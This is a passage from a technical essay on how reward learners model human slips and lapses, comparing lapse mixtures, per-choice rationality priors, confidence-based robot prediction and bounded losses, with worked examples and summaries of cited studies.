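*Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* (Jerdee and Newman, 2023) uses the same two quantities to model wins and losses. One parameter measures "luck", the chance of an upset regardless of strength, and the other measures "depth", which reflects how many distinct levels of strength the competition has. Social hierarchies tended to be deep and often had a nonzero chance of upset wins. Sports and games tended to be shallow, with little evidence of upsets beyond those that shallowness already implies. Sport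 could still involve slips that are hard to detect, because luck would be easiest to distinguish from a small difference in strength in extreme mismatches, and a shallow competition has few of those.

### The same problem in experiments on perception

Researchers who study perception have dealt with lapses for decades. They fit a *psychometric function*, a curve that relates the strength of a stimulus to how often a person responds correctly. Its threshold is the strength at which the person reaches a set accuracy, and its slope describes how quickly accuracy improves as the stimulus gets stronger.

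Without a lapse rate, one slip can ruin the fit. Suppose a viewer judges whether a shape is nearer or farther than a screen, and her threshold is a depth difference of 0.2 units. In ten trials at 5 units, 25 times her threshold, she presses the wrong button once. Researchers often model such errors with a bell curve, whose tails fall even faster than the Boltzmann formula. The probability of this error is then so small that ordinary software may round it to zero, making the log-likelihood minus infinity. The model can fit the error only if the estimated threshold is so high that 5 units looks difficult, although her other answers show that it was easy. With a lapse rate of 0.01, the error has a probability of 0.005 and a log-probability of −5.3, so the trials near her real threshold determine the estimate.

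Wichmann and Hill (2001) showed in simulated experiments that estimates of both threshold and slope can be severely biased when people lapse but the model assumes they don't. They recommended letting the lapse rate vary within a limited range, with every value equally probable beforehand, and reported that this practically removed the bias.

In 2012, Nicolaas Prins repeated the exercise and confirmed that assuming no lapses causes significant bias. But he found that significant, systematic bias remained in the threshold and slope even when he let the lapse rate vary, as Wichmann and Hill had suggested. The joint fit in the running example shows one way this can happen. When few trials are easy enough to isolate lapses, the fit can use ε to account for errors that the slope should account for, or the reverse.

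The problem is worse when an adaptive procedure chooses the stimuli, according to Prins in *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*. Such a procedure mostly presents stimuli that are likely to be informative about the threshold and slope. If the researcher frees the lapse rate only afterwards, the bias persists and may grow. If the procedure is instead designed to measure the lapse rate accurately, it uses many trials to estimate a parameter that is not of interest in itself.

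Prins proposes a procedure that tracks uncertainty about all the parameters but chooses stimuli to reduce it only for threshold and slope. It presents very easy stimuli to learn about lapses only when that is the best way to improve those two estimates. He also recommends fitting a single lapse rate to an observer's data from all conditions of an experiment. Each condition can still have its own threshold, and the lapse estimate draws on the few lapses from every condition.

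Both ideas are easy to apply to reward learning. A learner could ask a person a few questions with obvious answers, and it could share ε across tasks while inferring a new reward for each one. Like an adaptive experiment, a learner that asks only about options of nearly equal value would collect little evidence about lapses.

### Random answers in preference learning

In preference learning, a person compares two pieces of behaviour and a learner infers a reward from the answers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this method to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. Contractors compared pairs of clips lasting 1 to 2 seconds and typically took 3 to 5 seconds to answer. The researchers fitted the Boltzmann model for pairs but added a 10 percent chance that the person answered at random, reasoning that raters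 have a constant chance of error even when one clip is far better.

This is a lapse mixture with ε fixed at 0.1. It gives each answer a probability of at least 5 percent, so a wrong answer can lower the log-likelihood of the right reward function by at most 3 nats. Christiano and colleagues did not explain why they chose 10 percent. They tested several other design choices by removing them one at a time, but not this one. The simulated raters in those tests always preferred the clip with more reward, so removing the allowance for slips could not have shown its value.

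In the running example, a lapse rate of 10 percent sent β to infinity. Here the learner has no separate β, so it would increase the differences in reward instead. That increase is limited because the researchers penalised large weights in the neural network that computes the reward and rescaled its output to a fixed spread before training on it. An ε that is too high can therefore do less damage than the example suggests, though it still makes the learner discount correct answers.

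Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, estimated the rate of random answers instead of assuming it. People compared short drives by a delivery vehicle on a grid, where reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. The researchers fitted three preference models to 1,812 answers, each with and without random answering, and measured how well they predicted answers left out of the fitting. Average loss, in nats per answer, was 0.620 when preferences depended on the reward during the drive, 0.573 when they depended on regret, and 0.548 for a more flexible combination. Allowing random answers changed none of the three figures. Knox and colleagues called the result surprising and dropped the extra parameter.

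Their data were unlikely to contain the errors that the parameter is meant to account for. Before fitting any models, they had removed every participant who ever preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This excluded 35 of the 85 people who had passed a comprehension test. If even one remaining answer had given a model a loss of 10 nats, it would have raised the average loss by 0.006, enough to show in the published figures. The result suggests that few extreme errors remained after the filter, but it is weak evidence of how often people make them.

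Some published error rates are hard to compare because some papers simulate mistakes by flipping answers rather than choosing them at random. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with several simulated teachers, each with one kind of irrationality. One teacher flips the correct answer 10 percent of the time. A random answer is wrong only half the time, so flipping 10 percent of answers is equivalent to a lapse rate of 20 percent, twice the rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed.

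Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well when the teacher answered correctly, but often did poorly when the teacher could give wrong answers. Both assumed the plain Boltzmann model for pairs, even though one was a new version of Christiano and colleagues' method. The benchmark therefore shows that these learners are vulnerable to slips, but it didn't test whether a lapse mixture would protect them.

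Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, also simulated slips without including them in the reward learner's model. Each simulated user had a β between 0.1 and 10 and a mistake rate between 0 and 20 percent, which gave overall error rates mostly between 15 and 40 percent. They chose these ranges so that the error rates would resemble the 12 to 37 percent that earlier researchers observed in people. Their method combines the answers of 7, 11 or 15 users to each question before fitting a reward, and gives more weight to users it estimates to be reliable.

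Combining answers removes most slips if people slip independently. With seven users who each slip on 1 percent of questions, slips would make the majority wrong about three times in 10 million. But the method requires several people to answer every question, and it can't remove an error that most of them share.

### What researchers assume in 2025 and 2026

Recent work treats slips in different ways, and some of it varies only the temperature, 1/β. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests a method for correcting a faulty reward function with human comparisons. Its simulated raters follow the Boltzmann model, and doubling the temperature lowers a rater's accuracy on a pair from 90 to 75 percent. The method performed about as well after a slight increase in temperature but worse after a doubling.

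Raising the temperature is a poor way to account for costly errors because it mostly affects choices between options of similar value. For two options whose values differ by 20 at β = 1, doubling the temperature raises the error rate from 2 in a billion to about 5 in 100,000. A 2 percent lapse rate would raise it to 1 in 100.

The same is true of the noise test in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), where 33.6 percent of 300,000 simulated labels differ from those a noiseless rater would give. The predicted relation between the amount of feedback and performance still held, though slightly less tightly. Under the Boltzmann model, the noise falls mainly on pairs that hardly differ.

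Real data sets may contain comparable amounts of noise. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts the share of noisy pairs in alignment data at 20 to 40 percent. Slips are unlikely to be the main cause. For slips alone to produce that much noise, raters would have to answer 40 to 80 percent of questions at random, since half of random answers are right by chance. Close calls and disagreements between raters are more plausible sources, and both could easily inflate a lapse rate fitted to such data.

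*Residual Reward Models* (2025), a study of robots that learn from comparisons, uses both kinds of simulated rater. One follows the Boltzmann model and errs mostly on close comparisons. The other flips 10 or 15 percent of its answers, on easy comparisons as often as on hard ones. No reward function can explain a flipped answer that contradicts many others. An isolated flipped answer can be worse, because a reward function may well explain it, as when the learner with a fixed β inferred that the driver hardly minded the icy road.

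The open-source library imitation supports lapse mixtures through a noise probability setting in its preference model. The closest recent counterpart to the joint fit in the running example is in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026). The researchers asked seven language models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. The models often refused to choose, particularly in difficult moral cases, or stated that they were picking at random. To allow for this, the researchers used Jerdee and Newman's luck parameter, which gives exactly the two-option formula above.

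They fitted the rate of random choice together with the items' scores. Their prior for that rate was broad and centred on one half, and a bell-curve prior on the scores kept them from growing without limit. Because such a flexible statistical model may not be identifiable from data, they first tested it on artificial data with known parameters, which it recovered well in most conditions. Their design also helps, since every model compared every possible pair of 50 items many times, including pairs whose scores are far apart.

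### When a real preference looks like a slip

A learner that can treat any surprising choice as a lapse might ignore something the person wants. For example, the driver may have taken the icy road because she doesn't mind the danger. A robot that treated her choice as a lapse and tried to correct it would be overriding her preferences.

Under the mixture, a single choice still changes the learner's estimate, but less than it would without lapses. Suppose the danger is as bad to her as either a 10-minute delay, which would make the two roads equally good, or a 30-minute delay, and the learner starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 in favour of 10 minutes. If 10 minutes is right, she takes the icy road with probability one half. If 30 minutes is right, she takes it only in a lapse, with probability 0.01. Each time she takes it, the learner therefore multiplies the odds by 50. They become 1 to 20 after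 one such choice, 2.5 to 1 after two and 125 to 1 after three.

The multiplier is always 1/ε, so the assumed lapse rate determines how many times she must repeat her choice. With ε = 0.001, a single choice brings the learner to even odds. With the 10 percent that Christiano and colleagues assumed, it takes three choices to reach even odds and a fourth to exceed them. A designer who sets ε high to guard against slips also makes the robot slower to accept unusual preferences.

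With β fixed and no allowance for lapses, one choice outweighed any reasonable prior. Allowing for lapses makes the prior matter, as it should with only one observation. Under the normal prior centred on 30 minutes, a 2 percent lapse rate keeps the inferred penalty for the danger at 30 minutes until the standard deviation reaches nearly 7 minutes. Without lapses, it dropped to about 10 minutes at a standard deviation of 3. With a prior wider than 7 minutes, the learner still concludes from one choice that she probably doesn't mind the danger much.

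The mornings when she declines the icy road are also evidence. Someone who is indifferent would take it on about half the mornings when it is available. If she takes it twice and declines it eight times, the odds that she doesn't mind return to about 1 to 94. Repeated trips on the icy road change the learner's estimate only when they are frequent enough to look like a preference.

It can also lead the learner to a false conclusion. If she takes the road because she thinks it is gritted, the learner concludes after two icy mornings that she doesn't mind ice. A spell of inattention causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose one lapse makes another lapse on the next choice 50 percent likely. The second wrong turn then has a probability of 0.25 even if she minds the danger, so it should only double the odds that she doesn't mind it, from 1:20 to 1:10, but a learner that assumes independent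 lapses multiplies those odds by 50.

Researchers also dismiss surprising choices by hand when they clean their data, often more drastically than a lapse mixture would. Knox and colleagues took a preference for hitting a sheep as evidence that a participant was inattentive or understood the task poorly, and discarded all of that participant's answers. A lapse mixture would have given less weight to that one answer and kept the rest.

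Their reading was reasonable in a task with stated point values, but isolated slips probably don't account for all 35 exclusions. Each person judged 50 pairs. Even if every pair had offered a chance to prefer a collision, a 1 percent slip rate would have excluded 39 percent of people, slightly less than the 41 percent who were removed, and many pairs can't have offered that chance. Either people slipped more often than that or some had misunderstood the task despite passing the test. A lapse mixture handles slips better than misunderstandings, since a misunderstanding produces the same wrong answer each time.

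Cyclic preferences can also be mistaken for noise. One language model that Chawla and colleagues studied chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Random slips around a single ranking can't produce a stable cycle like this, because they move every choice probability towards one half without changing which of two options is more likely.

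For nearly every combination of model and task, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the choices came from one ranking plus independent noise. A mixture of several internally consistent rankings often predicted new choices better. In some combinations, the fitted mixture still put nearly all its weight on one ranking.

A driver can resemble a lapse mixture even when her choices are consistent. Suppose she avoids icy roads on most mornings but prefers to take the risk on the few when she is late for a meeting. If the learner has no data on the meetings, her hurried choices look like lapses at first. As they accumulate, they look like evidence that she doesn't mind ice on any morning.

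## Separate confidence for each observation

A lapse mixture assumes that each choice either follows the Boltzmann rule with the person's usual β or is random. Her reliability probably varies more than that. A driver may be alert one morning, tired the next and distracted the day after. A learner can allow for this by inferring a separate β for each choice. The costly error can then have a β near zero while the 100 routine choices keep a high one.

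### Why each β needs a prior

Suppose the learner knows the cost gaps and fits a separate β to each choice, allowing any value from zero up. Raising β makes correct choices more probable and errors less probable, so the 98 correct choices each get an infinite β and the three errors each get a β of zero. The model then gives every correct choice a probability of 1 and every error a probability of one half. Its log-likelihood is −2.1, compared with −14.4 for the lapse mixture, but it can't predict her next choice because nothing connects the β of one choice to the β of another.

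Fitting a separate confidence to each observation is no better for inferring rewards. Each candidate reward function would have a likelihood of (½)ᵏ, where k is the number of her choices that would be errors under that reward. Taking the icy mountain road would count as much as taking the slightly slower side street. The size of reward differences would not matter either, because at infinite β a difference of one second explains a choice as well as a difference of 20 minutes.

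The learner therefore needs a prior over β. The probability of choosing option a is then an average over the possible values:

P(a) = Σ_β P(β) × P(a | β)

The simplest useful prior has two values. The person has her usual β with probability 1 − ε and a β of zero with probability ε. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, so averaging the choice probabilities over this prior gives exactly the lapse mixture. The probability that a choice was a lapse is the probability that its β was zero. With a usual β of 4.57 and ε = 0.02, the learner's average estimate of β is 4.52 for a correct routine choice, 2.3 for a routine error and practically zero for the costly error.

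Perception researchers describe lapses similarly. Pisupati and colleagues explain that one common account treats an inattentive trial as having sensory noise with infinite variance, so the observer learns nothing from the stimulus and has to guess.

### Priors that make large errors gradually rarer

As the gap in value between the two actions grows, the error rate falls exponentially under the plain Boltzmann model but levels off at ε/2 under a lapse mixture. A prior that spreads β over a continuous range gives a result between these two.

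Suppose β is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some upper limit B. An error with gap d is reasonably probable only if β is below roughly 1/d, and the prior probability of such a low β shrinks in proportion to 1/d. Averaging over the whole range gives

P(error) ≈ ln 2 / (B × d)

as long as B × d is well above 1. Setting B to 34.7 gives the observed 2 percent error rate at gap 1. The limit has to be that high because the low values of β produce nearly all the errors.

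| Cost gap | Boltzmann, β = 3.89 | Lapse mixture, β = 4.57, ε = 0.02 | β uniform from 0 to 34.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| 20 | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁴ | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 200 | 10⁻³³⁸ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

If the learner estimates B from the data, the costly error hardly affects the estimate. The log-probability of an error depends on the gap d only through the term −ln d, which doesn't involve B. An error at gap 20 therefore changes the estimate exactly as much as one more error at gap 1 would. The predicted routine error rate rises from 2 percent to 3 percent, whereas with the shared β it rose to 22 percent.

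With the uniform prior, doubling the gap halves the error rate. In the chess endgames, doubling it cut the rate by a factor of 2.9, though those data cover only two gap sizes.

The prior near β = 0 almost entirely determines how fast the error rate falls at large gaps. If the prior excludes β below 0.5, the exponential decline returns, and an error at gap 20 has a probability of less than 1 in 22,000. Routine choices provide little information about this part of the prior, but it affects the inferred reward. In the earlier example, the odds that the driver hardly minds the icy road started at 1 to 1,000, and one trip raised them to 1 to 20 under the lapse mixture. The same trip raises them to 1 to 2 under the uniform prior, although both models predict the same routine error rate.

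### A reliability for every action

Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014) applied this idea to IRL in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*. In their example, most taxi drivers take passengers to their destination efficiently, but a new driver may misjudge some roads, and a dishonest one may take a detour to raise the fare. Zheng and colleagues call this *sparse noise*, meaning that most demonstrations are close to optimal and a few are far from it.

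This method replaces the shared β in the Boltzmann formula with a separate reliability α, between 0 and 1, for each observed action. Capping α at 1 doesn't restrict the model, because the learner can still make the rewards as large as needed to fit the data.

The prior should make most reliabilities close to 1 while leaving a fair chance of one near 0. Zheng and colleagues found no standard distribution between 0 and 1 with this shape, so they defined α through another variable, γ:

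α = exp(−γ²)

An action is fully reliable when γ = 0, and its reliability approaches zero as γ moves away from zero in either direction. The prior on γ is a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−c|γ|) for some constant c. Its sharp peak at zero encourages the learner to treat ordinary actions as reliable, and its long tails let the learner dismiss an extreme one.

A Gaussian prior, the bell curve, has much thinner tails than a Laplace prior. The probability of a reliability below 0.01 is about 7 percent with a Laplace prior close to the one in their experiments, but about 0.1 percent with a Gaussian prior of the same height at zero.

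If an action has a regret of 20 under the current reward, its expected reliability is about 0.02 with the Laplace prior and 0.08 with the Gaussian. Multiplying the regret by the reliability gives the error's remaining influence, so it acts like an error with a regret of about 0.5 under the Laplace prior and 1.6 under the Gaussian. The Gaussian prior still removes most of the error's influence, but the error continues to affect the reward estimate.

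The learner knows neither the reward nor the reliabilities, and each depends on the other. Zheng and colleagues alternate between them, a procedure known as expectation–maximization:

1. The learner starts with an initial guess of the reward.
2. It works out the Q values under that reward and infers how reliable each action was. An action that looks much worse than the alternatives gets a low reliability.
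3. It estimates the reward again, giving little weight to the unreliable actions.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the reward stops changing.

Step 2 has no exact solution, so the method approximates it using the fact that a Laplace distribution is a mixture of infinitely many Gaussians with different spreads. Each action then has two unknowns, its γ and the spread of the Gaussian that γ came from, and the learner updates them in turn. If an action looks bad, the likely values of γ move outward, which increases the estimated spread and lets γ move out further. This can't happen with a single Gaussian, because its spread is fixed. In the paper's tests, each update of γ took fewer than 80 random samples on average, and the two estimates usually settled within ten rounds.

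Step 3 uses the sampling method of Ramachandran and Amir, which takes a random walk through possible reward functions and averages the ones it visits.

### Tests on grid worlds and taxi routes

In the synthetic tests, simulated people had to cross a grid to an exit at the lowest total cost. Zheng and colleagues drew the reliability from a distribution with a mean of 0.9 for 90 percent of the routes and 0.1 for the other 10 percent. They compared their method with the same method using a Gaussian prior, and with Ramachandran and Amir's original method, which treats every action as equally reliable.

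The Laplace version did best on every grid size tested. It recovered the reward more accurately and was better at ranking the available actions and separating reliable routes from unreliable ones. The Gaussian version also separated the routes, but less well, and the original method did poorly on every measure.

These tests are only partly relevant to the costly error. To make bad routes easier to detect, Zheng and colleagues gave all the actions in a route the same reliability. A noisy route therefore came from someone who chose badly throughout, and the learner could combine the evidence from all of that person's actions. The running example has one bad choice among many good ones. Giving each action its own reliability is meant to handle that case, but the experiments didn't test that case on its own.

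They also used taxi routes from a part of Shenzhen with about 500 road segments. They set aside 15 percent of the more than 3,000 routes for testing, and all of these test routes came from taxis carrying passengers. Most of the training routes also came from occupied taxis, but 10 percent came from empty taxis or showed detours that people had labelled as obvious.

Nobody knows the true costs of the roads to the drivers, so the researchers measured how well each method predicted the test routes. For the Laplace version, the negative log of the average action probability clustered around 0.04, which is a probability of about 96 percent per action. The other two methods did significantly worse. The Laplace version was also the best at detecting empty taxis in four training sets from different days.

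The driver of an empty taxi is looking for passengers, so the best route is different from that of a driver with a fare. Discounting the empty trips makes sense when the goal is to learn how drivers reach a destination, but low reliability means only that the action doesn't fit the reward the learner is trying to estimate, not that the driver made a mistake.

The results also depended somewhat on the prior. Zheng and colleagues tuned its settings carefully, and when they varied its steepness, detection got worse at high values, where the prior allows for fewer large errors.

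### Confidence that changes over time

Zheng and colleagues' method treats each action's reliability as unrelated to that of earlier actions. But a robot near a moving person can use the person's last few seconds of movement to judge how well it will predict the next few. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that does this for a small quadcopter flying through a room where someone is walking.

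The robot assumes she follows the Boltzmann model and is walking straight towards a known goal. It keeps a belief over about ten values of β, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every movement. Using so few values keeps the calculation fast enough to run during flight.

If β is high, the robot predicts that the person will take a narrow path to her goal, and it can fly close to that path. If β is low, it predicts that she could go almost anywhere and keeps its distance. Suppose she steps around spilled coffee that the robot doesn't know about. Her detour looks irrational to the robot, so β falls and the robot gives her more room. Fisac and colleagues therefore call β *model confidence*. It describes how well the robot's model explains her behavior at that moment, and it can be low even when she is acting sensibly.

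Her behaviour may become easier or harder to explain over time, so the robot also gives older evidence less weight. Between observations, it moves its belief slightly towards equal probabilities for all values of β.

They recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter, which rejected plans with more than a 1 percent estimated chance of collision. They compared the changing β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10.

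| Setting | Result with a changing β |
|---|---|
| Known goal, no obstacle | About as safe and fast as either fixed value |
| Coffee spill the robot doesn't know about | Kept a greater distance from the person and arrived sooner |
| Walk that ends at an unknown goal | Similar distance, but several seconds faster |

A robot can be both safer and faster than one with β fixed at 0.05. The fixed-β robot predicts that a person could go anywhere, so it must avoid much of the room even when she is walking predictably.

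The comparison tests a changing β against only two fixed values, both extreme, so it doesn't show how much better a changing β is than a moderate fixed one. It also uses recorded walks, in which people can't react to the robot. Fisac and colleagues did fly a real quadcopter around a person, but only as a demonstration, without comparing methods.

### How long the learner remembers one error

Suppose a learner gives β values of 0.1, 1 and 4 a probability of one third each, then sees an error at gap 20. The error has a probability of 0.12 at β = 0.1, 2 × 10⁻⁹ at β = 1 and 2 × 10⁻³⁵ at β = 4, so the learner becomes almost certain that β is 0.1.

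If the learner assumes that β never changes, its estimate recovers slowly, because a correct routine choice is only 1.39 times as probable at β = 1 as at β = 0.1, and 1.87 times as probable at β = 4 as at β = 0.1. She has to make 54 correct routine choices in a row before β = 1 is as probable as β = 0.1, and 125 before β = 4 is. At that point β = 1 is still the most probable value, and β = 4 doesn't become more probable until the 204th choice.

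Fading shortens this a great deal. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, give an explicit rule, in which the learner mixes a small share of its initial belief back in before each observation. With a share of 5 percent, the belief after the costly error develops as follows:

| Correct routine choices since the error | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
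|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | nearly 0% |
| 1 | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| 3 | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| 6 | 34% | 14% | 52% |
| 9 | 9% | 12% | 79% |

With separate confidence for each observation, β = 4 becomes more probable than β = 0.1 after six correct choices, and β = 1 does so after nine. Each step returns about 1.7 percentage points of probability to β = 4, so its probability no longer has to recover from 10⁻³⁵.

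Fading limits how long the drop in the β estimate lasts, but doesn't prevent it. The next costly error will again move almost all of the learner's probability to β = 0.1, and for about six choices it will learn little from what she does. That caution is appropriate if the error began a spell of inattention, but if it was an isolated slip, a lapse mixture would have been better because it wouldn't have lowered the estimate.

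Fading also limits how much the learner can infer from a long record. In this example, the probability of β = 4 never rises above 93 percent, however many correct routine choices she makes in a row. A smaller share would raise that limit but slow the recovery.

Nakamura and Bansal tested their version on two scenes from a driving data set. In each, an autonomous car approaches a junction at 21 metres per second while a human driver does something that the car's neural network doesn't predict. One driver makes a U-turn from the rightmost lane, and the other drives past a stop sign too early. Without a confidence estimate, the car detected the danger 10 metres before the stop line in the U-turn scene and 6 metres before it in the stop-sign scene, and collided both times. With the estimate, it detected the danger 52 and 48 metres before the line and stopped in time. The confidence estimate rose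 again once the network began to predict the drivers correctly.

The researchers chose these two scenes because they expected the network to fail there, and they tuned the lowest allowed confidence by hand on the same scenes. The result therefore shows that the method can work, but not how often it would help in traffic. Raising the lowest confidence delayed the recovery, which makes sense because each ordinary action gives less evidence for telling the high and low values apart when they are closer together.

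### Faster predictions for several people

A robot usually doesn't know where a person is going either. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, keep a joint belief over β and the person's goal. When the person turns unexpectedly, the robot can then lower its confidence or shift its belief toward a different goal, depending on which explains the turn better.

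Calculating every possible future position for every combination of β and goal is slow, so the method instead simulates 8,192 possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor, each with a β and a goal drawn from the current belief. For one person this took about 8 milliseconds, or roughly 125 predictions per second, which is up to 300 times faster than a basic version of the same method on an ordinary processor.

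They then had a wheeled robot move among people in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room. With five people and 21 possible goals, it updated its predictions 11 times a second. When confidence was low, the predictions for several people filled most of the free space and left the robot almost nowhere to go, so the researchers ruled out sudden fast movements by people who were standing still. They also reset the robot's beliefs about β and the person's goal each time that person left a goal, which is an abrupt form of fading.

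They reported some near-misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and to people behaving differently from the model. They measured speed but did not compare safety with that of a robot using a fixed β.

### Spells of random choice

A similar method, from *Dynamic noise estimation* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), extends the lapse mixture. It assumes that a person is always either engaged, following the usual choice model, or in a random state, choosing without regard to value. One parameter determines how often she switches from engaged to random, and another determines how often she switches back.

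The formula is the lapse mixture with the fixed lapse rate ε replaced by p, the probability that she is in the random state just before a given choice. After each choice, the learner uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that she was in the random state, then applies the switching probabilities to get p for the next choice. An ordinary lapse rate is the special case in which her current state doesn't affect the chance that she will be in the random state next time.

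Suppose an engaged person enters the random state with probability 0.01 before each choice and, once in it, stays with probability 0.5. On average, she makes 2 percent of her choices in that state. After the costly error, the learner's estimate of the probability that she was in the random state is almost 1, so p for the next choice is 50 percent. If her next three routine choices are correct, p falls to 17 percent, then 6 percent, then 2.5 percent. If she instead gets the next routine choice wrong, the estimated probability that she was still in the random state is 98 percent, compared with only 50 percent if lapses were independent.

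The model also correctly handles a spell of inattention on the icy road. A second trip in a row only doubles the odds that she doesn't mind the danger, instead of multiplying them by 50.

Li and colleagues first tested this on 3,000 simulated people, each with one spell of random choices of any length up to the whole experiment. A model with a constant lapse rate attributed part of the noise to the engaged periods, so it predicted too many errors there and too few during the spell. The switching model avoided this and recovered the people's learning parameters more accurately, although its advantage was weaker when the spell filled less than 20 percent of the experiment.

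The benefit was smaller on real data. Li and colleagues used four published data sets with between 48 and 504 individuals each, and compared the models with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters. The switching model did significantly better on two of the four data sets. The median improvement in log-likelihood was between 0.16 and 1.21 percent, but the improvement was very large for a few individuals.

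When they replaced a constant lapse rate with the switching model, β rose significantly in two data sets, a gambling task and the second stage of a two-step decision task. This is their most relevant result for rationality estimates, and it is what one would expect if spells of random choice had been lowering the estimate. They also found that people were more likely to be in the inferred random state when they responded unusually fast or unusually slowly. The model did not use response times, so this is some independent evidence that it detects real disengagement.

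### Corrections that no available reward explains

In these methods, a low β can mean that the person chose badly or that the learner is missing something. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) focuses on the second possibility. In the paper, a robot arm carries a cup, and a person can push the arm to correct its path. She might want the cup to stay close to the table so it won't break if it falls, while the robot considers only speed and the distance to a laptop.

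The robot keeps a joint belief over β and the reward weights. It fixes the overall size of the weights so that β has a definite scale. If some set of weights explains the person's push well, the belief concentrates on those weights and a high β. If none does, low values of β become the most probable for every set of weights.

The robot can then stop and ask her what she wants, or ignore the push and carry on. Ignoring it follows from the mathematics because at β = 0 every action is equally probable under every reward. An observation that the robot assigns entirely to β = 0 therefore doesn't change its belief about the reward.

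Bobu and colleagues illustrate this with three demonstrations of moving a cup. A perfect, simulated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table produced the right weights and the highest β. A real person's attempt at the same task also produced the right weights, but with a lower β. The third demonstration was also perfect, but it aimed to keep the cup away from the person's body, a goal the robot could not represent. The robot's belief spread almost evenly over all the weights and concentrated on the lowest values of β. Under the usual interpretation of β, this flawless demonstrator would be the least rational of the three.

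A low β after the icy road doesn't necessarily mean the driver was careless. The estimate would be just as low if she was late for a meeting that the learner's model doesn't include. Asking her is therefore safer than ignoring her, especially when she is trying to correct the robot. A robot that dismisses every correction its model can't explain will override her when she is acting on something its designers left out.

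The method can also fail to detect that none of the rewards the robot considers matches what the person wants. Bobu and colleagues point out that one of these rewards may still explain a single correction fairly well, so the robot treats the mismatch as slight noise. This becomes more likely as the robot considers more kinds of reward, and it may take many varied corrections before no available reward can explain all the data.

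### Reliability that depends on the situation

Some errors depend more on the situation than on when they occur. Chess players blunder more in positions with a distant checkmate, and drivers probably choose worse at complicated junctions. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) therefore makes β a function of the state, β(s), equal to a weighted sum of the state's features. All visits to similar states share the same β, so the learner estimates only one weight per feature instead of a separate coefficient for every choice.

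With data from one person, the learner can't separate β(s) from the reward, because Lerner's formula contains only their product in each state. If the driver often takes icy roads, she may choose less reliably on ice or mind ice less, and either would produce the same data. Lerner solves this by observing several people who share the same goal but differ in where they are reliable, and attributing what they have in common to the reward. This works better for an experiment with a stated objective than for drivers, who may differ in how much they mind danger.

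The results are preliminary. In a small simulated grid, the method recovered the parameters Lerner had put in, but the paper reports only one such example. Lerner also planned to use recordings of 88 people playing the cooking game Overcooked, but did not run those experiments.

Every extra coefficient gives the learner another way to explain the same errors. *Impaired adaptation of learning to contingency volatility in internalizing psychopathology*, a study of how people learn when the odds of reward change, divided β into seven components for different experimental conditions. Adding a lapse rate to this model made its predictions slightly worse, by less than one standard error. The researchers noted that β and the lapse rate are both meant to capture noise in people's choices, and kept the model without lapses.

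### Discounting good choices because the reward is wrong

A learner uses its current reward estimate to assess how reliable each observation is. If that estimate is badly wrong, good choices look like costly errors, and the learner gives less weight to the evidence that could correct the estimate.

Suppose the icy road saves 10 minutes, and the learner has only two hypotheses. Either the driver doesn't mind the danger, or she minds it as much as a 30-minute delay. The second is true. She declines the road on 19 mornings and takes it once, by mistake. The learner uses the two-value prior with a usual β of 4.57 and a lapse rate of 2 percent. It alternates between estimating reliabilities and estimating rewards, as Zheng and colleagues do, and happens to start from the first hypothesis.

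Under that assumption, each of the 19 refusals is an error that wasted 10 minutes of her time, so the learner infers that she almost certainly made them at random. The one trip over the ice looks like a sensible choice. When the learner estimates the reward again, it puts nearly all the weight on that trip and again infers that she doesn't mind the danger. The next round gives the same result, and the procedure stops. Yet the 20 choices are about 10³⁶ times as probable if the danger is as bad as a 30-minute delay.

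The mistake comes from the search, since the right answer fits the data much better under the model. A learner that could raise the penalty in small steps might reach that answer. One that keeps a joint belief over rewards and reliabilities would not get stuck, because it compares both possibilities on all 20 mornings before judging which choices are reliable. Joint beliefs require a lot of computation when there are many possible rewards. A safeguard that requires less is to run the alternating procedure from several starting rewards and keep the result that makes the whole data set most probable.

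## Loss functions that limit the pull of extreme choices, and how the remedies compare

Lapse mixtures and separate confidence both change the model of how a person chooses. A designer can instead keep the Boltzmann model and change how the learner scores the fit. Maximum likelihood gives each choice a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the option the person picked. This loss has no upper limit, so one costly error can outweigh 100 routine choices. A *bounded loss* caps the loss from any single choice.

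### Generalized cross entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a bounded loss in 2018 for training neural networks on partly wrong labels. Their *generalized cross entropy* replaces −ln p with

(1 − p^q) / q

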